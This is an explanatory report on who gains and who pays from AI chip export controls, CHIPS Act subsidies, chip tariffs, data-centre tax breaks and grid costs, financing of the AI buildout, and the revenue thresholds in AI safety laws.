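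Micron, the American rival of Samsung and SK Hynix, relies less on factories in China. After the 2025 decision, an analyst quoted in Daily Sabah's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares fall as US makes China production harder* said that it could ultimately benefit Micron. American toolmakers also have a reason to want the Netherlands and Japan to match American rules, since foreign rivals can otherwise make sales that American companies have to refuse. A company's position therefore depends on where its factories are and which government regulates its competitors, as well as on its step in the supply chain.

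### Chip sellers and chip buyers in China

Huawei and Cambricon sell AI chips in China, so they gain customers whenever the US or Chinese government restricts Nvidia's sales there. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times what it had been a year earlier. SMIC, the contract chipmaker, benefits from the same orders.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud, mainly need chips for their own services and customers. Both asked Nvidia about buying the H200 soon after President Trump approved its sale in December 2025, according to Reuters. Alibaba's interests are more mixed than ByteDance's because it also has an established business designing AI chips, which could win more outside customers if Nvidia left the market.

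Chinese chips are a better substitute for running models than for training them. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026), Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute said that domestic processors can already handle many of the tasks involved in running a trained model. Training is harder because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. Chen thought the Nvidia chips already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to 12 months. *Global Times* is a state newspaper with a reason to play down the effect of American controls, so its account of the training problem is more credible.

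Beijing has steered buyers towards domestic chips without banning Nvidia completely. In August 2025 officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20. The *Financial Times* reported that in September China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. In November Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026 Beijing reportedly approved a first batch of purchases of Nvidia's H200 by large internet companies.

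China has also compensated some chip users. Chinese chips tend to use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent complained about the cost. Local governments then offered to cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, according to the *Financial Times* in November 2025. This resembles Peltzman's account of regulation as a compromise between producers and buyers.

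### Did Nvidia's market share fall to 8 per cent?

The research firm Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from about 40 per cent in 2025 to about 8 per cent by the end of 2026. Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on that forecast. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it shipped $2.4 billion of products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. H200 shipments in the previous quarter were worth at most about $1 billion, and Nvidia expects no such revenue in the quarter that ends in January 2027.

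If Nvidia sold few other AI chips in China, its sales there over those three quarters were at most $3.4 billion. That is about 7 per cent of the $50 billion market that Huang described in 2025, or 11 per cent if the market is worth $30 billion. Any sales in the spring of 2026 would raise the share. Bernstein's 8 per cent is therefore plausible as a share of the year's sales, but the size of the market is too uncertain to confirm it.

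A forecast of 8 per cent is too high for Nvidia's share of new sales in the last weeks of 2026, because licensed shipments have stopped. Nvidia's share of the chips in use is probably far higher than 8 per cent, because Chinese companies still run Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years. None of these measures includes smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Evidence on lobbying in China

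Chinese companies lobby on national policy, often by approaching officials directly. The political scientist Scott Kennedy documented this in *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), using interviews in the steel, consumer electronics and software industries. But China has no public register of lobbying like those in Washington and Brussels, and its press can't freely report disputes between companies and the government.

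Chinese companies also have good reason to keep their objections private. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation in a speech. So ByteDance's silence on Chinese chip policy is very weak evidence of what it wants.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. Chip orders are probably the most useful, since a company that tries to buy H200s while officials are promoting Huawei's chips shows a real preference. But orders don't show what the company asked the government to do. Most evidence of those requests comes from unnamed people who speak to foreign news organisations, and some of them may work for companies that want the restrictions lifted. The complaints about electricity costs are one of the few cases where both a request and a response became public, and even that account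 depends on unnamed sources.

Official reports of meetings are another substitute. At a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was less worried than before about China's lack of its own chips and operating systems, according to the *People's Daily*. That message supports a policy of buying Chinese chips, which helps Huawei. But the Communist Party owns the newspaper, so the report shows what the party wanted to publicise and may leave out what other companies said.

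### Controls and self-sufficiency

China's market for chipmaking equipment stayed at about $49 billion in 2025, while Japanese toolmakers' sales there fell. MIR, a Japanese research company, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of spending on equipment for making circuits on wafers rose from 10 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2025. In etching, one of Tokyo Electron's main businesses, their share rose from 10 to 37 per cent.

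Export controls only partly explain why Chinese equipment suppliers have gained market share. Their share of equipment for testing and packaging chips, which faces fewer controls, also nearly doubled, from 19 to 36 per cent. Beijing was also pushing for self-sufficiency before the controls began. But the controls gave customers a reason to buy a worse machine from a supplier that Washington couldn't cut off.

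The controls also gave Chinese toolmakers and chip designers a reason to press Beijing to keep favouring domestic suppliers, even if Washington relaxes its rules. These firms now have factories, staff and customers that they could lose if foreign products returned. Chip users such as ByteDance may also become less opposed to favouring domestic suppliers once they have paid to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips.

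American allies could also reduce their reliance on American technology, though to a lesser extent. The foreign direct product rule gives their toolmakers a reason to do so and their governments a reason to help. ASML would find that difficult because it makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego. China is already trying to take advantage of the allies' frustration. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports that *Global Times* urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure after the New York project ran into trouble. But Samsung and SK Hynix have little to gain from a self-sufficient China, because CXMT and YMTC would take some of their customers.

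## Who wants public support for chip factories and data centres, and who pays?

Chipmakers, carmakers, defence contractors and most large technology companies want the US government to help pay for chip factories. Few businesses object, because taxpayers as a whole bear the cost. Data centres also have powerful supporters, but the centres can raise other customers' electricity bills, so residents, consumer advocates and some manufacturers have organised against them.

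### The coalition behind the CHIPS Act

In 2021 a worldwide chip shortage stopped production at car factories across the United States. The country's share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent. Congress responded in August 2022 with the CHIPS Act, which provided $39 billion for chip factories and created a 25 per cent tax credit for building and equipping them.

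Chipmakers wanted the subsidies in the CHIPS and Science Act, carmakers wanted a steadier supply of chips, and defence contractors wanted a secure source of chips for weapons. States such as Ohio, Arizona, Texas and New York wanted the factories. This range of interests gave the bill support in both parties, and 17 Republican senators voted for it.

The supporters disagreed over who should benefit most. Carmakers wanted Congress to reserve money for the older chips that cars mostly use, while a coalition that included Apple, Google and Microsoft warned against favouring one industry. Congress set aside $2 billion for older chips. Reuters reported in July 2022 that some chip designers were considering opposing the bill because they own no factories and would gain far less than Intel, which does.

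By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) and combine direct funding and loans.

| Company | Award (up to, $ billion) |
|---|---|
| TSMC | 11.6 |
| Intel | 7.9 |
| Micron | 6.2 |
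| Samsung | 4.7 |
| Fifteen other companies | 5.8 |

Four companies, two of them foreign, received 84 per cent of the support. Only about 10 per cent of the direct funding went to current-generation and older chips, so carmakers benefited much less from the grants than their place in the coalition might suggest.

Construction unions also supported the factories, but in 2023 Arizona's building trades council fought TSMC over its plan to bring in workers from Taiwan. They settled that December, when TSMC agreed to support a training programme and the council accepted some foreign specialists. The council wanted union members to get the jobs and did not oppose the subsidy, so the dispute is weak evidence of a class division.

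It is hard to tell how much investment the subsidies caused. In the *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (2026), 18 business associations credited the tax credit with more than $640 billion of investment in 30 states. But TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, two years before the credit existed, and later brought forward production at its second factory because of demand for AI chips. A working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service found that chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the subsidies, which suggests that the prospect of public money changed their plans.

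### The credit on a $10 billion factory

A company has to negotiate a grant with officials, but it can claim the tax credit without negotiating if its factory meets the conditions. The credit is a percentage of what the buildings and equipment cost for tax purposes (their "basis"), according to The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs offer many taxpayer-friendly provisions*. Land and ordinary offices don't qualify.

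Suppose a factory costs $10 billion, including $500 million for land and offices. The company must subtract the credit from the cost it later deducts from its taxable profits, so it loses part of the benefit to the 21 per cent corporate tax.

| $ million | 25% credit | 35% credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying cost | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Credit | 2,375 | 3,325 |
| Value of lost deductions | 499 | 698 |
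| Net benefit | 1,876 | 2,627 |

The increase to 35 per cent is worth about $750 million to this company after tax. It applies to property that comes into use after 2025, including at factories that companies had already decided to build when the rate was lower. For those factories, companies receive more support than they needed to go ahead.

The higher rate raised the expected credit on Micron's first two factories in Clay, New York, from about $11.3 billion to about $16 billion, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Trump's Big Bill Boosts Micron's Tax Break for Chip Plants*. The factories will cost about $48 billion. The credit for this site is more than twice Micron's entire CHIPS Act award.

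President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs were a better way to make companies build. Four months later he signed a tax law that increased the act's investment tax credit. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Applauds Passage of Strengthened Semiconductor Investment Credit* (2025) called the increase a top tax priority. The change was a small part of a very large bill and attracted little public attention. Culpepper expects business to do well under these conditions.

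In May the 18 associations asked Congress to extend the credit beyond its deadline at the end of 2026 and to include chip design, which would give companies such as Nvidia and AMD the benefit they missed in 2022. The associations' members include carmakers, medical device makers, telephone companies, defence contractors and software firms. Leddy reports in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* that both parties' leaders on the Senate Finance Committee also want an extension. One pending bill would add materials used in chipmaking, and its House version would extend the credit through 2031.

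The best-known opponents are free-market groups such as the Cato Institute. Cato's Michel wants the credit to expire. No comparable group of companies has campaigned against it, as the research on trade politics would predict, because no identifiable group pays for the subsidy. But wide support doesn't guarantee that Congress will find time for the credit. On 30 November lawmakers had less than three weeks left in session, and Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) listed permitting reform among their priorities but not the chip credit.

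### The government's stake in Intel

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that a grant should cover 4 per cent or less of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron got below that level by promising to invest more. Samsung's award was 12.8 per cent of its planned $37 billion investment in Texas, so the company would have to invest about $119 billion to reach 4 per cent without giving up any of the award.

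Intel made a different deal in August 2025, when the government agreed to release $8.9 billion in exchange for 9.9 per cent of the company, which would make the government Intel's largest shareholder. Of the $8.9 billion, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's factory grant, and the rest was for a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to discourage a sale of that business.

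Taxpayers can now gain if Intel's shares rise, but the deal also released Intel from the construction milestones in its original grant. Intel had already delayed its first Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, partly because of weak demand, and in July 2025 it said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers. Owning shares is a weaker way to get a particular factory built than setting construction milestones.

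The stake also gives the government a financial interest in the success of one chipmaker while it regulates that company's competitors. GlobalFoundries, another grant recipient, had to clarify that the government had not taken a stake in it. In June 2026 a Senate panel proposed an oversight board and congressional briefings for the Pentagon's own investments in companies (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

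### Why tariffs split the coalition

A subsidy and a tariff can both encourage companies to build chip factories in the United States. Taxpayers pay for the subsidy, while companies that buy imported chips pay much of the tariff. A carmaker can therefore support the subsidy and oppose the tariff without contradicting itself.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating chip imports under Section 232, a law that lets the president impose tariffs for national security. Tesla, General Motors and Ford expressed reservations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Chip Tariff Threat Sparks Pushback From Tesla to TSMC* (2025), which reviewed more than 150 comments. In a joint letter published by the Consumer Technology Association (2025), business groups supported domestic chipmaking but opposed broad tariffs on products that contain chips. Two of the signatories, the Alliance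 for Automotive Innovation and Autos Drive America, also signed the 2026 letter in favour of the tax credit.

Even chipmakers with American factories had reasons to be wary of tariffs. They import equipment and materials, and many of their chips cross borders several times before they are finished. Intel asked for exemptions for these inputs and for some of its foreign-made products, according to Wccftech's *Intel, Qualcomm, Micron urge Trump administration to exempt chip materials from tariffs*. TSMC warned that tariffs could reduce demand enough to hamper its plans for Arizona. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main association, asked in its *SIA Comments Executive Summary* (2025) that any tariff be narrow, phased in and not charged on American content.

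Taxing the chips inside other products could also be hard in practice, because the importer of a washing machine may not know where each chip in it came from or what it cost. In a later coalition letter, the Consumer Technology Association and other groups said that suppliers often keep this information private and that it can change during production.

The tariff of January 2026 avoided most of these conflicts. It charges 25 per cent on advanced chips bound for China, but otherwise covers only a narrow range of AI chips and exempts those for American data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, largely free of this tariff. A 25 per cent tariff on all of them would have cost $35.8 billion if imports had stayed the same.

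Hyperscalers therefore have a lot at stake in the tariff exemption. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents Amazon, Google and Meta among others, estimated that removing it would cost the economy about $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Those companies would pay much of the tariff, so the estimate needs independent checking. A government report that could decide the exemption's future was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

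In September Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming but would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Such a tariff would favour TSMC, Samsung and Micron over competitors with no American factories. It would also substitute for a subsidy, because chipmakers would build in the United States to avoid the tariff rather than to collect a payment. This would shift some of the cost from taxpayers to chip buyers.

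### Tax breaks, land and permits for data centres

The federal tax code has no tax break specifically for data centres, according to the Congressional Research Service, but they benefit from tax breaks available to many businesses. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. For $10 billion of servers, that cuts the first year's tax by $2.1 billion, compared with $420 million a year if the company spread the deduction evenly over five years. The total saving is the same, but the company gets it sooner. In *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies*, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is critical of large technology companies, calls on Congress to end this treatment for data centres.

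More than 30 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. The exemption is worth more to a data centre than to most businesses because servers are expensive and wear out or become obsolete within several years. At a 6 per cent tax rate, a company saves $60 million on each $1 billion of servers, and saves again when it replaces them.

Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. The state legislature's auditors reported in December 2024 that its tax exemption for them had saved companies about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. They found that the industry supported about 74,000 jobs, mostly through construction, while a typical data centre employed about 50 people full-time once it was running. Over ten years, the state recovered about 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up.

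That return depends heavily on how many data centres would have come to Virginia without the exemption. In 2019 the same auditors estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by companies that used the exemption would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If the share is lower, the state gave up more revenue for data centres it would have got anyway. Some counties also benefit much more than the state's accounts show, because they collect property tax on the buildings and servers. In one county, data centres provided almost a third of local revenue.

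The federal government mainly offers land and faster permits. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for large data centres, including projects that need more than 100 megawatts of electricity. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for data centres and power plants. This help costs the Treasury much less than a tax credit, but it can harm neighbours if a faster review misses damage to air or water.

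### OpenAI's request and the "backstop"

In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI proposed extending the federal tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI servers, electrical transformers and the specialised steel they contain (Lehane, 2025). It also asked for faster permits, and for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of scarce materials and grid equipment.

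OpenAI and its partners planned to invest more than $400 billion in data centres over three years. If all of that qualified at 35 per cent, the credit would come to $140 billion, more than four times the direct funding awarded to chip factories. Their actual credit would be lower because land and some other costs wouldn't qualify. But other developers and hyperscalers could also claim the credit, so the total cost to the government could be much higher.

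The request was also an attempt to widen the coalition. Steelmakers and transformer manufacturers have little reason to lobby for OpenAI's data centres unless the same bill gives them a credit. Lehane argued that public support would reduce the risk of early investment and help the United States keep up with China, which added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51.

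In early November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the financing of data centres. A backstop is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. It lowers interest costs even if the government never pays anything. Cutting the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by two percentage points would save the borrower $200 million a year, while taxpayers would take on the risk of default.

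Friar soon said that the word had muddied her point, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks of the White House said there would be no federal bailout for AI. These quick replies suggest that the idea was politically damaging even for an administration that wanted more data centres.

Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that OpenAI might be borrowing and making deals on such a scale that the government would have to rescue it. She also accused the company of seeking loan guarantees that could support its own data centres. That went beyond Lehane's written proposal, which concerned guarantees for manufacturers and their materials. Her objection to the tax credit was better supported, because he had asked for data centres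 to qualify. Banks and other lenders to data centres would also gain from a backstop.

Congress had not extended the credit to data centres by December 2026, and the expansion bills Leddy describes would not do so either. Warren and Michel, who are far apart politically, both criticise data-centre subsidies.

### Who pays for the grid

The largest cost of a data centre to other people may be higher electricity bills. A utility adds up the yearly cost of its power stations and lines, and state regulators divide that cost among groups of customers, often by how much each group uses when demand is highest. A data centre usually pays for its own connection. It is harder to decide who should pay for new power stations and lines that serve everyone but that the utility needs only because of the data centre.

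Suppose a utility's network costs $900 million a year and its customers use 9,000 megawatts at the busiest hour. Its 2 million households use half of that and pay $450 million. A new data centre would need another 1,000 megawatts, and the utility expects to spend $200 million a year on new equipment to supply it. The table shows several possible results.

| | Data centre pays per year | Households pay per year | Change per household |
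|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the same average cost per megawatt | $110 million | $495 million | +$22.50 |
| Data centre pays for all the new equipment | $200 million | $450 million | $0 |
| Utility builds the equipment, but the data centre never opens | $0 | $550 million | +$50 |
| Grid has spare capacity, so new equipment costs only $50 million; average cost for all | $95 million | $427.5 million | −$11.25 |

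In the first row, the data centre pays the same rate as other customers but still raises their bills, because new equipment costs more per megawatt than the old network. In the last row, it lowers their bills by sharing the cost of existing equipment. Data-centre companies often cite this benefit, but whether it occurs depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has.

Virginia's auditors found that the state's existing rates charged data centres for the costs they caused. But they estimated that future growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill at the state's largest utility by 2040. Even if rates divide today's costs fairly, a shortage of power can still raise prices for everyone.

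Wholesale markets can spread costs further. The PJM market pays power companies for promising to have enough capacity available, and the price of that capacity rose about ninefold between 2024–25 and 2025–26. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63 per cent, of the total cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. Power-station closures and changes to market rules also raised the price, so the exact share depends on the monitor's simulation of a market without data centres.

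Hyperscalers and AI developers want fast connections and enough power. Companies that make turbines, transformers and cooling systems want the orders, and construction unions want the work. Many utilities also support data centres because regulators let them earn a return on what they build. A utility that invests $1 billion, half of it from shareholders, earns $50 million a year if regulators allow a 10 per cent return on the shareholders' half.

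Manufacturers that use a lot of electricity have different interests. An aluminium smelter can't easily move to a cheaper grid, and it may compete with foreign smelters that don't face the same prices. In Ohio, a group of large industrial users and the state's consumer advocate backed a proposal by the utility AEP Ohio. It would make new data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it as unfair to their industry. Ohio's regulators approved the main terms in July 2025. These terms protect other customers from the result in the third row of the table.

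Utilities don't always side with data centres. AEP Ohio wants to sell them power, but it also wants protection if they leave. Lehane's letter instead proposed letting data centres connect sooner if they agreed to cut their use when the grid was under strain. That would reduce the need for new equipment, but only if the data centres could cut back at the busiest hours.

Some companies now promise to pay more of the cost voluntarily. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would seek electricity rates high enough to cover its data centres' costs and would stop asking for reductions in local property tax. Anthropic promised in February to pay for grid upgrades and offset price increases caused by its data centres. Both companies need local approval to expand, so these promises serve their business interests. Customers can rely more on an enforceable rate like Ohio's, because a company can withdraw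 a promise.

### How opposition grew

A September 2025 poll by the news outlet Heatmap found that 44 per cent of Americans favoured data centres near their homes and 42 per cent opposed them. Local opposition was already delaying projects. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of data centres blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Its totals include projects with other problems, such as a shortage of power, so local opposition didn't cause all the delays.

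By July 2026, 14 state legislatures had considered bills to restrict new data centres, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. A Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium. Opposition to data centres helped shape several races in the November midterms, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

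New York went furthest on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. The moratorium lasts up to a year while officials study the effects on the grid, water and air, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Projects seeking a combined 12 gigawatts or more, including data centres, were waiting to connect to the state's grid. Under Hochul's wider plan, developers would have to contribute to grid upgrades, and the state would reconsider their tax breaks.

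The order remained New York's main restriction in early December. State lawmakers had passed a bill with stricter rules, which was on its way to Hochul on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). Residents of upstate New York and environmental groups were urging her to sign it. Most other restrictions in the United States are local, so a company that fails to get approval in one county can often try another.

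Chip factories face local opposition too. Micron's plan in Clay involves filling more than 200 acres of wetlands and has faced lawsuits and demands for binding environmental commitments. Amkor, which packages chips, moved a planned Arizona factory after residents worried about industrial chemicals in their water, though the city gave other reasons. These disputes have stayed mostly local, perhaps because a chip factory offers thousands of permanent jobs and few people blame it for their electricity bill.

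### Factories in Dresden and Kumamoto

Germany and Japan have brought chip users into their subsidised factories as part-owners. In Dresden, TSMC is building a factory with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which each own 10 per cent. Germany is providing up to €5 billion, about half the cost. In Kumamoto, Japan agreed to pay up to ¥476 billion towards TSMC's first factory there. Sony and the car-parts maker Denso bought small stakes in it, and Toyota did so later. American carmakers lobbied for the CHIPS Act but do not own shares in the main factories it funds.

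Part-ownership gives chip users more influence over what a factory makes. The Dresden and Kumamoto factories focus on the older kinds of chip that cars and industrial machines need, while most CHIPS Act money went to the most advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service suggests that an older-generation factory can lead to an advanced one, as in Kumamoto, where TSMC is building a second factory beside the first.

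Large subsidies don't always produce factories. Germany offered Intel almost €10 billion to build in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in 2025 as its business weakened. The European Union's Chips Act set a target of raising Europe's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors expects the share to reach only about 12 per cent.

### Conditions on public money

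The CHIPS Act came with security conditions. A company that accepts a grant may not expand its advanced chipmaking capacity in China by more than 5 per cent over ten years. A similar rule applies to the tax credit, and a company that breaks it may have to pay the credit back.

South Korea's government asked the United States to double the limit to 10 per cent, because Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China. The Commerce Department kept it at 5 per cent. In 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, objected to some of the grant conditions, which included sharing unexpectedly high profits with the government. The companies still took the money, so they must have considered the grants worth the conditions.

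In 2024 Congress removed one condition of CHIPS Act funding by exempting many projects from federal environmental reviews, which chip companies had said caused delays. The European Commission approved the Dresden subsidy on condition that the factory prioritise European orders during a shortage, and Japan required the Kumamoto factory to keep producing for at least ten years.

None of these rules concerns the safety of AI models. The closest American example was an order that President Biden signed in January 2025 to offer federal land for AI data centres. Companies that built there would have had to meet security standards and evaluate the national-security risks of models developed at the sites. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any company had built a data centre under it, and issued a new one that kept the offer of federal land but dropped the model evaluations. The new order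 did not cite any company's objections, so there is little basis for saying which businesses, if any, were responsible for the change.

A safety condition would fit a data-centre subsidy better than the chip credit, because chipmakers mostly don't train AI models and have little control over who does. OpenAI's request would have put public money into the buildings where developers train them. Lehane's proposal for the credit offered no safety commitments in return. The Bloomberg Government commentary *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* argued that Congress should attach measurable public-benefit requirements to any such support. Developers would have more reason to accept those requirements for a 35 per cent credit than for a faster permit, but a credit that large would be much harder to get through Congress.

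## What does finance want from AI policy?

Finance has no common position on AI policy because lenders, venture investors, banks and insurers have different stakes in AI. Lenders to data centres need tenants who keep paying rent. Venture investors need a few young companies to become enormous, and the most vocal investors oppose new duties on AI developers. Banks that use AI want fewer overlapping rules, while liability insurers want to avoid losses they can't estimate. A single institution can also have several interests. A large bank may finance a data centre and also worry that models running there will help hackers attack the bank.

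### Who lends to data centres

Hyperscalers used to fund most of their data centres from their own profits, but in 2026 they borrowed heavily. That November, the Federal Reserve examined this borrowing closely for the first time. The figures below come from its report, as summarised in Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The "seven companies" are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

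| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| New debt for advanced computing, 2026 to October | over $680 billion |
| The same, all of 2023 | $130 billion |
| Outstanding public debt for advanced computing | over $1.1 trillion |
| Seven companies' debt on their own balance sheets | about $800 billion |
| Seven companies' leases that have not started yet | over $1 trillion |
| Seven companies' guarantees and purchase commitments | over $2 trillion |
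| Exposure of the largest US banking groups | close to $1 trillion |

These sums overlap, so they can't be added together. The figures for leases and guarantees are maximum amounts over many years, and companies will owe some of the money only if a project fails. But the $680 billion leaves out some private deals, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

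Advanced computing accounted for about 31 per cent of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives a Bank of England estimate of 8 per cent, which covers only hyperscalers' bonds. Those bonds were expected to exceed $305 billion for the year.

Much of the risk is in leases. Suppose a developer builds a data centre for $10 billion and borrows $8 billion at 7 per cent over 15 years. It owes its lenders about $880 million a year. A hyperscaler rents the site for $1 billion a year after running costs, which covers the loan payments and leaves the developer about $120 million. If the hyperscaler leaves after five years, the developer still owes about $6.2 billion, and if the site then sells for $4 billion, the lenders lose $2.2 billion. But if the hyperscaler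 has guaranteed that the site will be worth at least $6 billion, it pays the $2 billion difference and the lenders lose only $0.2 billion.

The Bank for International Settlements calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but mostly stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. Private-credit funds, which lend outside the public bond market, provide much of the money. According to the Financial Stability Board, asset managers run these funds and usually decide whom to lend to, while insurers and pension funds supply capital. Some asset managers also own insurers. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and various private lenders hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt.

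Banks lend to many of these funds, so a bank can lose money on a data centre it never financed directly. The Chicago Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, says this indirect exposure is hard to measure. The $1 trillion figure for the largest banking groups is a poor guide to their likely losses, because it includes lending to financially strong technology companies and to utilities. The Federal Reserve described the banking system as sound.

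### What lenders need from government

A lender to a data center earns the same interest whether the tenant does fairly well or brilliantly, so it cares mainly about avoiding failure. It therefore has reason to want steady demand for computing and quick, affordable grid connections. A limit on how much computing power developers may use would matter far more to the lender than a law that makes a frontier developer publish safety reports, which has almost no effect on whether the rent arrives.

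A ban on new data centres would divide lenders. It could ruin those who had financed a half-finished site but help those who had financed a completed one, because its tenant would have fewer other sites to rent.

Export controls can also affect the value of a loan. Some companies borrow against their AI chips, and chipmakers may guarantee the chips' future value. If controls prevent the sale of used chips abroad, the chips fetch less and the chipmaker may have to pay more on its guarantee. Nvidia and some lenders therefore share a reason to keep foreign markets open, apart from new sales there.

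Lenders would gain most from a public guarantee. OpenAI quickly backed away from the idea of a federal "backstop" in 2025, but Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, argues that one already exists. Private equity firms own life insurers that hold AI-related loans, and if a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. Dayen, who writes for the left-leaning *American Prospect*, goes too far in saying that this covers all of an insurer's liabilities. The funds cap what each policyholder can receive, often at $250,000 to $300,000, and other insurers pay into them first. But many states let those insurers deduct the cost from their taxes, so taxpayers can end up paying part of it.

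These guarantees protect policyholders, not AI companies, but they may still make risky data centres easier to finance, because policyholders have less reason to check how their insurer invests. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reports that state insurance regulators began questioning the credit ratings on insurers' data-centre investments in June 2026. A better rating generally lets an insurer hold less capital against a loan, so stricter ratings could make data centres more expensive to finance. Few voters will hear about this dispute, which by Culpepper's argument should help the insurers.

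There is much less public evidence of what private-credit funds have asked governments for. Their interests are clear from their loans, but the funds may not need to lobby because hyperscalers and developers already lobby for power and permits.

### Andreessen Horowitz and "Little Tech"

Andreessen Horowitz has the most developed AI policy of any venture firm. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July 2024, its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, argued that bad government policy was the main threat to start-ups and that large companies use regulation to protect themselves from smaller competitors. The firm wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI, mostly under existing law, and to leave model development largely alone. It also defends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and wants Congress to preempt state laws on AI development.

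The economic argument, which is Stigler's applied to AI, is that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If a law costs every developer $2 million a year, a company with $10 million in revenue loses a fifth of it, while one with $5 billion loses 0.04 per cent. Start-ups also have fewer lawyers to work out whether a law applies to them.

But the main American safety laws exempt small companies from their heaviest duties. The table compares them with two broader laws.

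| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, including those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; no minimum revenue |
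| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Makers of AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending; no minimum revenue or computing power |

An Nvidia H100 chip might do 400 trillion useful operations per second during training. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Very few start-ups spend that much on one model. A well-funded start-up could do so, but until its revenue passed $500 million, California would impose only lighter duties on it, such as publishing a basic report on a new model and reporting serious incidents.

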